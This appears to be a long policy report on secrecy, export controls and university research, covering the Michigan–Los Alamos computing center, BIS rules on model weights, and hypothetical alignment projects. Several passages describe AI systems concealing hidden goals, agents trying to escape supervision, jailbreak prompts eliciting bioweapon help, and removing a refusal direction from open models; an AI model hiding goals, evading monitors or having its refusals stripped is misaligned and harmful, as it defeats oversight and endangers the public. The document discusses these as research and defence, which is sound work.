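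That comes to about $2,470 per square foot, roughly twice the rate for an ordinary engineering and science building that Idaho proposed at the same meeting. Once a university has paid for such a room, it has a reason to look for classified contracts that would use it.

### The Michigan and Los Alamos computing center

In December 2024 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced plans for two adjacent computing centers in Washtenaw County. According to the university's *U-M, Los Alamos to develop AI research facility in Michigan* (2024), one was for Los Alamos scientists working on "critical national security AI challenges" and the other for professors and students. In August 2026 the university chose a site on Textile Road in Ypsilanti Township, near the Huron River.

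The University of Michigan's published Q&A about the project lists medicine, new materials, clean energy and weather prediction among the likely subjects. Los Alamos would also work on protecting the power grid from cyberattacks and on "nuclear stewardship," which means using computer models to check that aging warheads remain safe and reliable without exploding one.

Los Alamos has been more direct about the weapons work. A laboratory spokesperson told Salem that the center would support research on nuclear weapons and on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads (*Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research*, 2026). Exchange Monitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of the laboratory, said at an open house that such research would be a big part of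 the mission. He also said that one of the two planned computers would handle "secret restricted data," according to Planet Detroit's (2026) summary of the student newspaper's report. Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons information.

The university says its own center is for unclassified "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers publish and share broadly. This is almost exactly the definition of fundamental research in NSDD-189. The building would thus house both fundamental research and some of the government's most closely held information, separated by a wall.

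### Who pays and who gets the space

The total cost is $1.25 billion. The university's plan gives these shares:

| | Los Alamos | University of Michigan | State of Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | $300 million | $220 million | $100 million |
| Financing it would arrange | none | $630 million | none |
| Floor space (square feet) | 240,000 | about 50,000 | none |
| Computing capacity | about 90% | about 10% | none |

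The capacity figures come from Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). The station disclosed that the University of Michigan holds its broadcast license.

Whether this is a good deal for the university depends on how one measures its share. It would have about 17 percent of the floor space, and 17 percent of the total cost is roughly $215 million, close to its direct contribution. But it would have only about 10 percent of the computing capacity, and 10 percent of the cost is $125 million, well below that contribution. Jay Coghlan, who runs the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, called the project "a real sweetheart deal for Los Alamos Lab" in WEMU's *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will feed nuclear* (2026).

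The $630 million matters more. Fox 2 Detroit's *UM approves $1.25B supercomputing center in Ypsilanti Township* describes Los Alamos as a tenant. If the lab's rent covered the debt, the university would be paying a reasonable price for its own space. If the lab never moved in, the university would owe money on a very large building designed for Los Alamos.

That risk is real because Los Alamos has not promised any money. University president Domenico Grasso told Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, that the laboratory had not committed any funds, according to Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*. The university's published answers still describe "an agreement" under which the laboratory "will directly contribute $300 million." A Los Alamos spokesperson told Giella that the center was not in the future budget plans of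 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory.

An MLive article reposted on *Debbie Dingell*, VoteWiser's news page about the congresswoman, gives further details from Grasso's October 8 letter. The memorandum between the university and the laboratory creates no legal obligations. Federal money could arrive only after the building was substantially complete and Congress had appropriated funds for it. The university would pay for any cost overruns.

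### What the university would know

University officials would know the size of the building, how much power and water it used, and the terms of any lease. They would also know about the research in the academic center and Michigan's $40 million in unclassified contracts with Los Alamos. Grasso (2026) and the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, told Dingell in a July letter that the campus police would guard the site in coordination with Los Alamos.

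Rohde reports that university officials admit they would probably not know what Los Alamos scientists were doing on their own computers. The university would have to take the laboratory's word for how much of the work concerned old warheads and how much concerned new ones. A professor with a joint appointment and a clearance might learn something about a particular project, but could not tell the Regents about it unless they were cleared too.

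The university held the contracts at Willow Run, so its committee could at least reject a proposal. At the new center, the university would be closer to a landlord, and a rule like Michigan's 1968 limit on weapons research would have no university contract to apply to.

The university's public answers are confusing. In a passage on safety, officials wrote that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong at specialized federal sites, "not university-based research environments." Further down the same page, they describe the larger part of their own project as a federal facility whose work includes classified research. Both statements could be true only if the Los Alamos part is not really a university environment, which would make it harder to explain the project as part of the university's mission.

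### The case for the center

Grasso mainly argues that Michigan's researchers need far more computing power. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the university, told Fox 2 Detroit that his group studies only brain tumors because it lacks the computers to study other cancers. University researchers have built an AI tool that examines tissue during brain surgery. The university says the tool has cut the rate at which surgeons leave cancerous tissue behind from one case in four to one in 25.

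The university also cites its long record of open work with Los Alamos. Scientists at the two institutions have written nearly 2,000 papers together, and since 2017 the laboratory has published more with Michigan than with any other university. This record is good evidence that a weapons laboratory can be a productive partner in publishable science, but it does less to support the case for this building, because those papers did not require Michigan to house a classified computer.

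Grasso and Mason wrote that the center would not make or store nuclear weapons or hold any nuclear material. Dingell had also asked how the center's modeling would affect military technology, and their answer to that was vaguer. They called modeling "fundamentally different" from manufacturing or testing, but conceded that the work could serve the laboratory's core mission of providing nuclear deterrence options for the military. They wrote that plans for computers beyond the laboratory's next machine were not final, but that it was reasonable to assume those computers would contribute to nuclear security.

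### Rohde's case against it

Rohde argues that a university exists to advance and share knowledge, and that a building devoted mostly to secret weapons research does neither. She also warns that, with civilian science agencies facing deep cuts, professors doing unclassified research are likely to choose questions that interest Los Alamos, much as Michigan's philosophers once fitted their theories of logic to a surveillance program. Students would then learn those subjects and build careers on them.

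Fitch gave her some support, describing the partnership as a "loop" in which national security money funds basic science and the civilian research "spins into nuclear weapons." A five-year, $15 million Los Alamos grant is already paying Michigan researchers to improve the modeling of turbulent plasma, which is useful for fusion energy, understanding stars and designing weapons.

Her prediction that research priorities will shift is plausible, and the university's answers do not rule it out. Her claim that the partnership will bring more classification to Michigan's own research is less certain. The plan keeps the academic center unclassified, and a professor there could publish a paper on plasma even if Los Alamos later used it for a warhead. NSDD-189 protects that kind of openness regardless of who else might use the result.

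Rohde also overstates the cost. She writes that Michigan's support for Los Alamos would "dwarf" its investment in all its other research, comparing $850 million with the $699 million of its own money that the university spent on research in fiscal 2025. But the $850 million is a one-time sum that includes borrowing, and the $699 million is one year's spending.

Her use of Willow Run also contains a tension. She argues that keeping the secret laboratory apart from the campus put it outside the university's mission, and that bringing it closer distorted the faculty's research. If both arrangements failed, she objects to having such a laboratory at all, and dividing the space differently would not resolve her objection. That position is coherent, and Michigan's own science professors nearly reached it in the 1950s. She recommends a university-wide inquiry followed by a binding decision.

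An outside observer quoted by News From The States said that universities have worked with weapons agencies for decades, but that this partnership may differ in how much of its research is classified.

### The vote and the opposition

The Regents approved the project on November 19, 2026, by seven votes to one. They authorized $785 million in construction costs. WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing* (2026) puts the initial phase at $450 million.

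Paul Brown, who cast the only vote against it, objected to the site, not to secrecy or weapons research as such. He said the university could find "a community that will consent." Most of the local opposition is also about the site. Residents worry about noise, electricity and water. The full center could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day. The United Tribes of Michigan said the site might contain burial grounds, and the university replied in October that a preliminary search had found no sign of artifacts. Dingell came out against the project in September, saying that it had moved faster than the consultation and that the roles of the university and the laboratory were still unclear.

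In February 2026 the township's leaders asked the university to build at Willow Run instead, where the old laboratories stood. The university studied the site again and rejected it, mainly because of contaminated soil and complicated property rights. By August the township's attorney, Doug Winters, opposed building the center anywhere in the township.

The township cannot refuse permission, because Michigan's constitution gives public universities enough autonomy to ignore local zoning. State House Democrats introduced a bill in June to take that power away. In WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center* (2026), Winters argues more narrowly that the exemption should not cover a project that is 90 percent for Los Alamos. This could be awkward for the university, which has to present the building as a university project to keep its exemption, even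 though presenting most of it as someone else's helps when people ask about nuclear weapons.

Nearly 400 people attended a town hall on the night of the vote, and the township authorized Winters to use "all legal means." Giella's report of November 24 describes these threats but no lawsuit. Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson supports a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Winters hopes it will cover this project. The university insists that the facility is not a data center, so whether a moratorium applies will depend heavily on its wording. Environmental studies continue until March 2027, and construction is due to start late that year. The university's timeline has the facility opening in 2030, while reports of the vote give 2031.

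### What this means for a doctoral student

A doctoral student needs a thesis that her examiners can read and future employers can find. Under Wisconsin's 2005 policy, she may not start a thesis that requires secrecy, or continue one that comes to require it, unless the vice chancellor makes an exception.

Suppose an American student at Idaho uses the new secure room to study a weakness in a dam's control system. If the government has classified the weakness, she cannot describe it in a thesis that goes into the library, and every examiner who reads about it will need a clearance. She would do better to write about something unclassified, such as a general method for finding such weaknesses. Bernard-Donals noted that researchers can often publish parts of a classified project, but usually only with the sponsor's approval. The sponsor might take months to answer. Another student in her group,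 who came from India on a visa, could not enter the room and might need an export license to read the draft.

A professor has the same problem when she applies for tenure. The university asks outside experts to judge her work, and most of them cannot read a classified report. A cleared colleague can say that her classified research is excellent, but the committee cannot check. If she spent three of her first six years on that research, her publication list may look like that of someone who did half as much work. Bernard-Donals singled out untenured professors and doctoral students for this reason.

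At Michigan, the Indian student could use the academic center to model turbulent plasma and publish her results. An American classmate could also seek a clearance and move to the Los Alamos side, perhaps through the joint training programs the two institutions plan, but the Indian student could not. If their adviser held a joint appointment, he might know from his classified work which simulations were worth running but be unable to tell her why.

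Nuclear subjects carry another risk, because Restricted Data is secret even if no official has classified it. Most plasma physics falls well outside that category. A student whose model might reveal something about a warhead should have her adviser ask the Energy Department about the model before she bases a thesis chapter on it.

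## Academic alignment research under the rules in force

Most alignment research needs no security clearance or secure room. Export rules are more likely to affect it, for example when a professor studying why language models deceive their users has a student on a visa or has borrowed a company's model. Since November 19, 2026, those rules have had no entry specifically for AI models, but they still control the most advanced chips and forbid help with certain weapons. For most alignment projects, the legal result depends on who funds the work, who can block a paper and whether the researchers plan to publish.

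### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that added model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to the Commerce Department's control list under their own entry, 4E091. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the rule the first export control on model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control model weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A model's design and supporting code are often public, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who steals the weights can copy them at once. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a thief can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping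 to build a weapon.

The control covered unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. No university was likely to reach the threshold alone. A cluster of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 79 years to reach it.

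BIS exempted weights that a developer had published, partly because small independent groups use them to study model safety. The exemption removed little from the control at the time, because BIS knew of no openly released model above the threshold. Researchers could train a published model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. That limit was at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 16 years on the same 100 chips.

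The threshold could also rise. A company could freely export a secret model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a secret model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ was exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free to download.

The rule was fairly lenient toward foreign researchers in the United States. Its license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by an organization based in the United States or in one of 18 other low-risk places, such as Canada and Japan. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher on Stanford's payroll could therefore have worked with controlled weights without a license, though a visiting student paid by a university in Beijing might have needed one.

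Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so a university lawyer who looked up model weights in the summer of 2026 would still have found a control that the government had promised not to enforce.

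BIS removed the entry in an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The rule also removed a companion provision that had extended the control to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers chips and data centers but not model weights or university research.

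Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR after the removal. A company may still need a license to send them to a sanctioned country, or to someone it knows will use them for a weapon. But because they are no longer on the list, a professor can normally share them with a student of any nationality if the company allows it. BIS could restore the control quickly. In 2025 it put the original control into effect first and asked for comments afterwards, though it gave exporters four months to comply.

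### What the November rule still controls

The rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. It keeps the controls on advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and the associated software and technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also kept a worldwide rule that keeps many foreign-made chips under American control after someone builds them into a server.

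On campus, export controls on technology matter more than those on hardware. A Chinese student may run experiments on her university's H100 chips, because running a program does not teach her how to make a chip. Showing her a chip company's confidential design data would probably require a license.

The bigger change concerns computing power. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows this position but does not entirely reverse it. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or certain other countries. National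 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 chips would exceed the limit.

That article also points out that the rule does not apply to data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A doctoral student from Shanghai can therefore use her university's cluster or rent time on one in Virginia.

A joint project with a Chinese company could be more difficult if the computing happens abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the limit also covers access by a customer from another country who is "participating in the training" of models for a Chinese company. For example, an American professor might rent only 20 chips in Malaysia to train a safety filter with Alibaba, but BIS adds up all the covered access at a data center, so the center could already be over the limit. The center or its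 supplier would normally have to get the license, and might turn her away instead.

BIS's explanation also mentions customers who provide models to a Chinese company. Someone could argue that a professor does this when she posts a model on a public website. That would be a strange reading, since published software is outside the EAR, but that exclusion might not rule it out because the control applies to the chips, not the model. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and universities would do well to ask it to reject this reading.

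The part of the rule about remote computing may also be open to challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS's authority is unclear. A successful challenge would leave the ordinary chip export controls in place.

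Some restrictions apply even to items not on the list. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a copy of the regulations, has separate sections on exports for nuclear uses, for missiles and drones, and for chemical and biological weapons. Another provision forbids Americans to support such weapons programs, or military intelligence agencies in China and several other countries. It can apply even if everything the American uses is public. An alignment researcher could violate it by helping a Chinese military intelligence agency make its model follow orders more reliably, using only published methods.

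In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that providing advanced chips or services for training models on behalf of Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military intelligence uses.

### Money, papers and people

Much of the money for academic alignment research comes from private donors and foreign governments. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. The British government's AI Security Institute started an international fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including a contribution from OpenAI. In the United States, NSF began a $20 million program on the safety of learning systems in 2023, which Open Philanthropy partly funded.

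These sums suggest that NSDD-189 protects a smaller share of alignment research than of physics, because the directive covers only federally funded work. They do not cover the whole field, however, and some of the money goes to nonprofits rather than universities. The directive would apply to a study in the NSF program but not to one funded only by the British government or a foundation. The EAR exclusion does not depend on the source of funding, so it is the only one of the two that matters for many alignment groups.

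Professors in the field publish much as other computer scientists do, in conference papers and free preprints, often with their code. Their work, such as a method for detecting deception, therefore easily meets the requirement that researchers ordinarily publish such results. AI companies publish some of their alignment research, but they usually treat the training recipes for their best models as proprietary and keep many of the details secret.

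Federal statistics do not separate alignment researchers from other computer scientists, so the share who are foreign nationals has to be estimated from broader figures. In NSF's recent surveys of new doctorates, people on temporary visas earned roughly three-fifths of American doctorates in computer science. If alignment groups recruited at that rate, about 99 in 100 groups of five students would include at least one person on a temporary visa.

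*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2024) found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates have become citizens or permanent residents and no longer count as foreign under export law, so the 38 percent figure overstates the problem. Even so, a rule that excluded Chinese nationals would probably remove people from many alignment groups.

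### A foreign student and an open model

A doctoral student from Shanghai, working on an NSF grant, wants to know what makes a language model refuse a dangerous request. She downloads an open-weight model and compares its internal activity on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did a study of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models, they found one pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusals. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing.

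The student needs no license. Weights on a public website normally count as published, which puts them outside the EAR. Her findings are fundamental research because she intends to publish them and is free to do so. Because the NSF funds the project, NSDD-189 also protects her paper and her place on the project.

The EAR treat information as published only if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Some companies release "open" weights under licenses that limit who may use or redistribute them, and a cautious lawyer might not call those weights published. While 4E091 was on the list, this could have mattered for a very large model. Now the student would normally need no license even if the lawyer is right, because no entry on the list covers the weights.

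Her paper could help someone strip the safeguards from an open model, but as with the H5N1 papers, that danger does not affect whether it is excluded from the EAR. If she made a modified model and kept it secret for a start-up company, that model would come under the EAR because she would no longer intend to publish it, but her paper would still be excluded.

### A company's unreleased model

Companies sometimes let outside researchers test a model before its release. Suppose a company pays a university team to look for hidden goals in an unreleased model. The team signs a confidentiality agreement, and the company has 30 days to check each draft for its own secrets.

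NSDD-189 does not apply to research funded only by a company. If an NSF grant also covered a student's salary, the directive would limit what NSF could demand, but it would not stop the company from insisting on secrecy.

Under the EAR, the model and the findings must be assessed separately. The company does not intend to publish the weights or a description of how it trained the model, so neither qualifies for the exclusion. The team's own findings do qualify, because the exclusion still applies when a company checks a paper for confidential information it gave the researchers. The team could report, for example, that the model concealed its goal in a third of the tests without revealing how the company built it.

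If a broader right of review let the company block a paper for any reason, including embarrassment, the researchers would not be free to share their results. The findings, like the model, would then not count as "intended to be published." The university should therefore pay closer attention to the reasons for which the company can review a paper than to how many days the review can take.

The way the company gives access also matters. It could send the weights to the university, or keep them on its own computers and let the team send prompts and read the answers. BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not receive an export if she cannot download it and gets no code or controlled technology. The bureau was considering users abroad, but the same reasoning should help a foreign student at an American university, who also learns little about how the company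 built the model. But a team that only reads answers cannot study the model's internal computations, where a hidden goal may be easiest to find.

The findings count as fundamental research if the company can remove only its own secrets, but the model does not. This currently makes little difference to most foreign students because unpublished weights are not on the list. The confidentiality agreement is the bigger obstacle. The company may refuse to let foreign students take part, and other scientists cannot repeat the tests until it releases the model. This project would also suffer most if BIS brought back 4E091. Under the 2025 wording, students on the university's payroll would probably keep their access, but those on foreign scholarships might lose it.

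### A Pentagon contract with a veto

The Army hires a university group to build a monitor that raises an alarm when an AI agent tries to escape supervision. The contract contains the Pentagon's disclosure clause, so the group must get approval before it publishes.

NSDD-189 applies here and gives the professor a strong argument. The work is unclassified, the Army is paying a university for it, and computer scientists ordinarily publish this kind of result. The Army should therefore either classify the information, find a statute that supports the restriction, or let her publish. Ashton Carter's 2010 memorandum gives her a second argument because it treats nearly all Pentagon-funded applied research on campus as fundamental.

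Both arguments are useful mainly before the university signs the contract. It should ask the contracting officer to determine in writing that the project is fundamental research. With that determination, the group could publish without approval if the Pentagon's 2026 changes have kept the exception for fundamental research. The EAR exclusion should then still apply if the contract contains no other restriction.

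If the university signs without the determination, the research does not count as "intended to be published," because a government sponsor can withhold permission to publish. The results are then subject to the EAR until the Army clears each paper.

Whether a student from India then needs a license depends on what the group builds. A general monitor for software agents probably appears on no control list, so the student could keep working on it but could not present it at a conference without the Army's approval. If the group adapts the monitor to the control system of a military drone, the ITAR would probably cover the work. Every foreign student would then need a license or an exemption, and a Chinese student would have almost no chance of getting either. John Reece Roth's project went wrong partly because he treated a military contract as ordinary campus research. A university could avoid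 much of this trouble by putting the general research and the drone work in separate contracts.

### Results withheld as dangerous

In the last project, the researchers themselves limit what they publish. A foundation pays a group to test whether people can use prompts to get AI models to help with biological weapons. The group finds a set that works on several companies' systems. It publishes the success rates and a possible defense but decides never to publish the prompts.

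NSDD-189 does not apply because there is no federal money. For the same reason, the government has no control over the prompts and cannot classify them.

The published part of the study is outside the EAR, but the prompts are subject to it because the group does not intend to publish them. BIS's test makes no exception for good motives. The prompts would also be outside the EAR if the group genuinely intended to publish them and was only waiting 90 days so that the companies could repair their systems.

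The prompts themselves are probably not on any export control list, so the group could usually share them with foreign colleagues. The models' answers need more care because Commerce controls some technology for producing dangerous pathogens. An answer that only repeats a textbook would not fall under that control, but one with unpublished laboratory detail could. The group should have someone with the right expertise read the answers before giving them to a foreign student or sending them abroad.

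The EAR's list-based controls would let the group put everything on a public website, but the group might need a license to give only the most dangerous part to a careful laboratory in Singapore. The same difficulty arose when editors considered redacting the H5N1 papers. The rule gives researchers a small legal reason to publish everything or share nothing, although limited sharing with people who can fix the problem is often the safest choice.

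If the foundation could block any paper it considered dangerous, all the group's results, including the harmless ones, might lose the exclusion until the foundation approved them. The group would be better off promising to consult the foundation while keeping the final decision on publication.

### Does alignment research make models more capable?

None of these verdicts depends on whether a project makes AI systems more powerful. This still matters, because governments and companies are more likely to want to keep research secret if it gives them an advantage.

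The best-known example is a method that uses human ratings to train a model. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began with GPT-3, which continued text well but often failed to do what a user asked. People wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the team trained the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

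OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion weights to do what users intended, and human raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The company used a closely related method for ChatGPT later in 2022. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to adopt this technique from alignment research.

One reply is that the training added little ability, because GPT-3 already had most of the relevant knowledge and the ratings taught it to use that knowledge when asked. Some evidence supports this. The trained models got worse at several standard language tests, a loss the team called an "alignment tax," and the researchers had to mix in some of the original training to reduce it. The raters were also judging how well an answer served the user rather than how hard a problem the model could solve.

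Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, accepted in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the research had probably sped up AI, but he thought the effect was modest because companies would have found similar techniques anyway. If they had found them later, he argued, people would have underestimated what existing models could do, and the eventual jump would have been more sudden.

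The distinction between adding ability and bringing it out is real, but it would not reassure a security official, because an enemy with GPT-3 and the method would have a more useful system than one with GPT-3 alone. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, because secrecy achieves little if others will soon make the same discovery. The Corson panel used similar reasoning when it asked whether the United States was the only source of a technology.

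Alignment research also varies in how much it would help a rival. A study that measures how often a model lies may help very little, while a cheaper way to train models to follow complicated instructions could help a lot. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. Scores on many of the tests, though not all, rose closely with ability, so a better score on those tests might show only that the model was more capable.

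The 2025 control on model weights did not distinguish safety training from other training. BIS counted later training toward the 10²⁶ operations that triggered the control, so teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests brought it closer to being covered, just as teaching it to write better code did. This was sensible for a rule about finished models, because the same weights contain the results of both kinds of training. It would be a poor way to judge a research paper, which may describe only one.

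## Academic alignment research under a state-controlled AI program

As of late November 2026, the United States has no state-controlled AI program. Private companies develop the most capable systems, and professors who study how to keep those systems under control work under the ordinary rules on funding, publication and exports. But several writers and one congressional commission have proposed that the government take charge of AI development, and some of them envision secrecy like the Manhattan Project's. Unless Congress passed a new law, how much of that secrecy applied to a professor's research would depend mostly on how closely the professor worked with such a program.

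### Proposals for a government program

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state-controlled AI program in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government project to be under way by 2028 at the latest, with a few hundred leading researchers working at a secure site. He didn't think the government would need to nationalize the companies. Its relationship with them might be more like the Pentagon's with Boeing, and companies could develop civilian uses privately once the most dangerous period had passed.

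In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner wants every researcher on the project to have a clearance, work in a room approved for classified material and know only what the job requires. He would protect model weights and "algorithmic secrets," the methods companies use to build better models. Universities hardly figure in this plan. He thinks nearly all important progress now happens inside companies, and he calls academia "surprisingly irrelevant" to it.

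In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AGI usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. Its recommendation did not address publication or university research.

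Some people want state control for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to oligarchs. A program built on that objection might publish more than the companies do now, because its purpose would be to make AI developers accountable to the public.

Others oppose a state-controlled AI program or doubt that it will happen. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises about AI's military importance plausible but disputes that a government takeover follows from them.

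### What the government is doing now

The closest thing to a national AI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which created it, compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission is meant to apply AI to scientific problems such as fusion and new materials, using a shared platform of government supercomputers, data and models. The order gives the government no control over the companies that build the leading AI systems.

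The order requires any outside researcher who uses the platform to follow classification and export rules and pass "the highest standards of vetting." But it also requires the energy secretary to report each year on publications and student participation, so President Trump evidently expected some of the work to be open. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that the order does not cite particular regulations, which leaves the Energy Department to decide how strict the requirements will be.

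Universities lead 168 of the Genesis Mission's first 278 projects, or about 60 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects. The 12 larger awards announced in October cover subjects such as geothermal energy, enzyme design and quantum magnets, and none is for an alignment project. Darío Gil, the mission's director, wants to share its tools with scientists across the country and "with our collaborators around the world," according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

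Funding is also far below the trillions Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis and companies another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Both houses of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

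Trump created a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead…* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The Hindustan Times' list of subjects in the force's reported charter includes cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and whether AI companies should have to report security breaches, but not university research. The outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, who told universities in 2001 that NSDD-189 would stay in effect.

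Clayton wants the government to regulate as "the cop on the beat" without holding developers back, MeriTalk (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department has formed its own task force to coordinate cases of AI misuse, including by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). None of these bodies develops frontier models or decides what professors may publish.

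### The legal routes to closure

A government that took over frontier AI could make much of the research secret without a new law. Most of what AI companies know cannot currently be classified because the government does not own or control it. If the government bought a company, it would own the company's training methods, safety tests and model weights, and officials could classify whatever fell within the existing categories.

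An arrangement like Boeing's would give officials less power to classify research. They could classify what the company produced under its government contract, but perhaps not methods it had developed with its own money. Under either arrangement, they could not classify a professor's paper unless it drew on the program's secrets or the government had some claim to its results.

The president could also withdraw NSDD-189, or add a sentence to it excluding research on advanced AI. Agencies could then demand a veto over papers from unclassified alignment grants without citing a statute, and the middle category that the Pentagon gave up in 1984 would return. Research without federal money would be unaffected. Withdrawing the directive would also indirectly narrow the export exclusion, because each professor who accepted a veto would lose the exclusion for her project.

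A third possibility is that BIS puts model weights back on its export control list and adds methods for training or controlling AI. The export control law exempts the bureau from the usual duty to take public comments first, so it could act within weeks. But these additions would not stop a professor from publishing unless BIS also rewrote the exclusion for fundamental research, and requiring a license to publish a scientific paper would invite a First Amendment challenge.

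Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, brought such a challenge in the 1990s against rules that required a license to publish the source code of his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither court considered model weights, and a judge might give them less protection than a paper or a program because they are billions of numbers that people don't read.

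Patent secrecy orders would restrict alignment research the least, because they require a patent application and alignment researchers usually post preprints instead. A secrecy order cannot recall a preprint. An order under the Invention Secrecy Act lasts for a year at a time. Violating it can bring two years in prison, and the applicant may ask for compensation.

The broadest route is a statute modeled on the nuclear category of Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, or the use of those materials to generate energy. Only data that the government has released is exempt. The definition does not require the government to own the data or pay for the research. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb component privately at home creates Restricted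 Data immediately, even if the government doesn't know about her work.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes this act as a precedent for AI. Agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and publishing that research would have consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. This would be milder than the nuclear rule if research became secret only after an agency named the kind of research to be classified. A rule closer to the nuclear one would make all research on, say, training advanced models secret from the start, and officials would then release it piece by piece. That would be a strange starting point for AI because much of the research is already published.

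### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the Restricted Data rule against people who had never had access to classified information. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had used published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for The Progressive, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. When the magazine sent part of the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, the department replied that the article contained Restricted Data. The magazine refused to remove the material, and the government sued.

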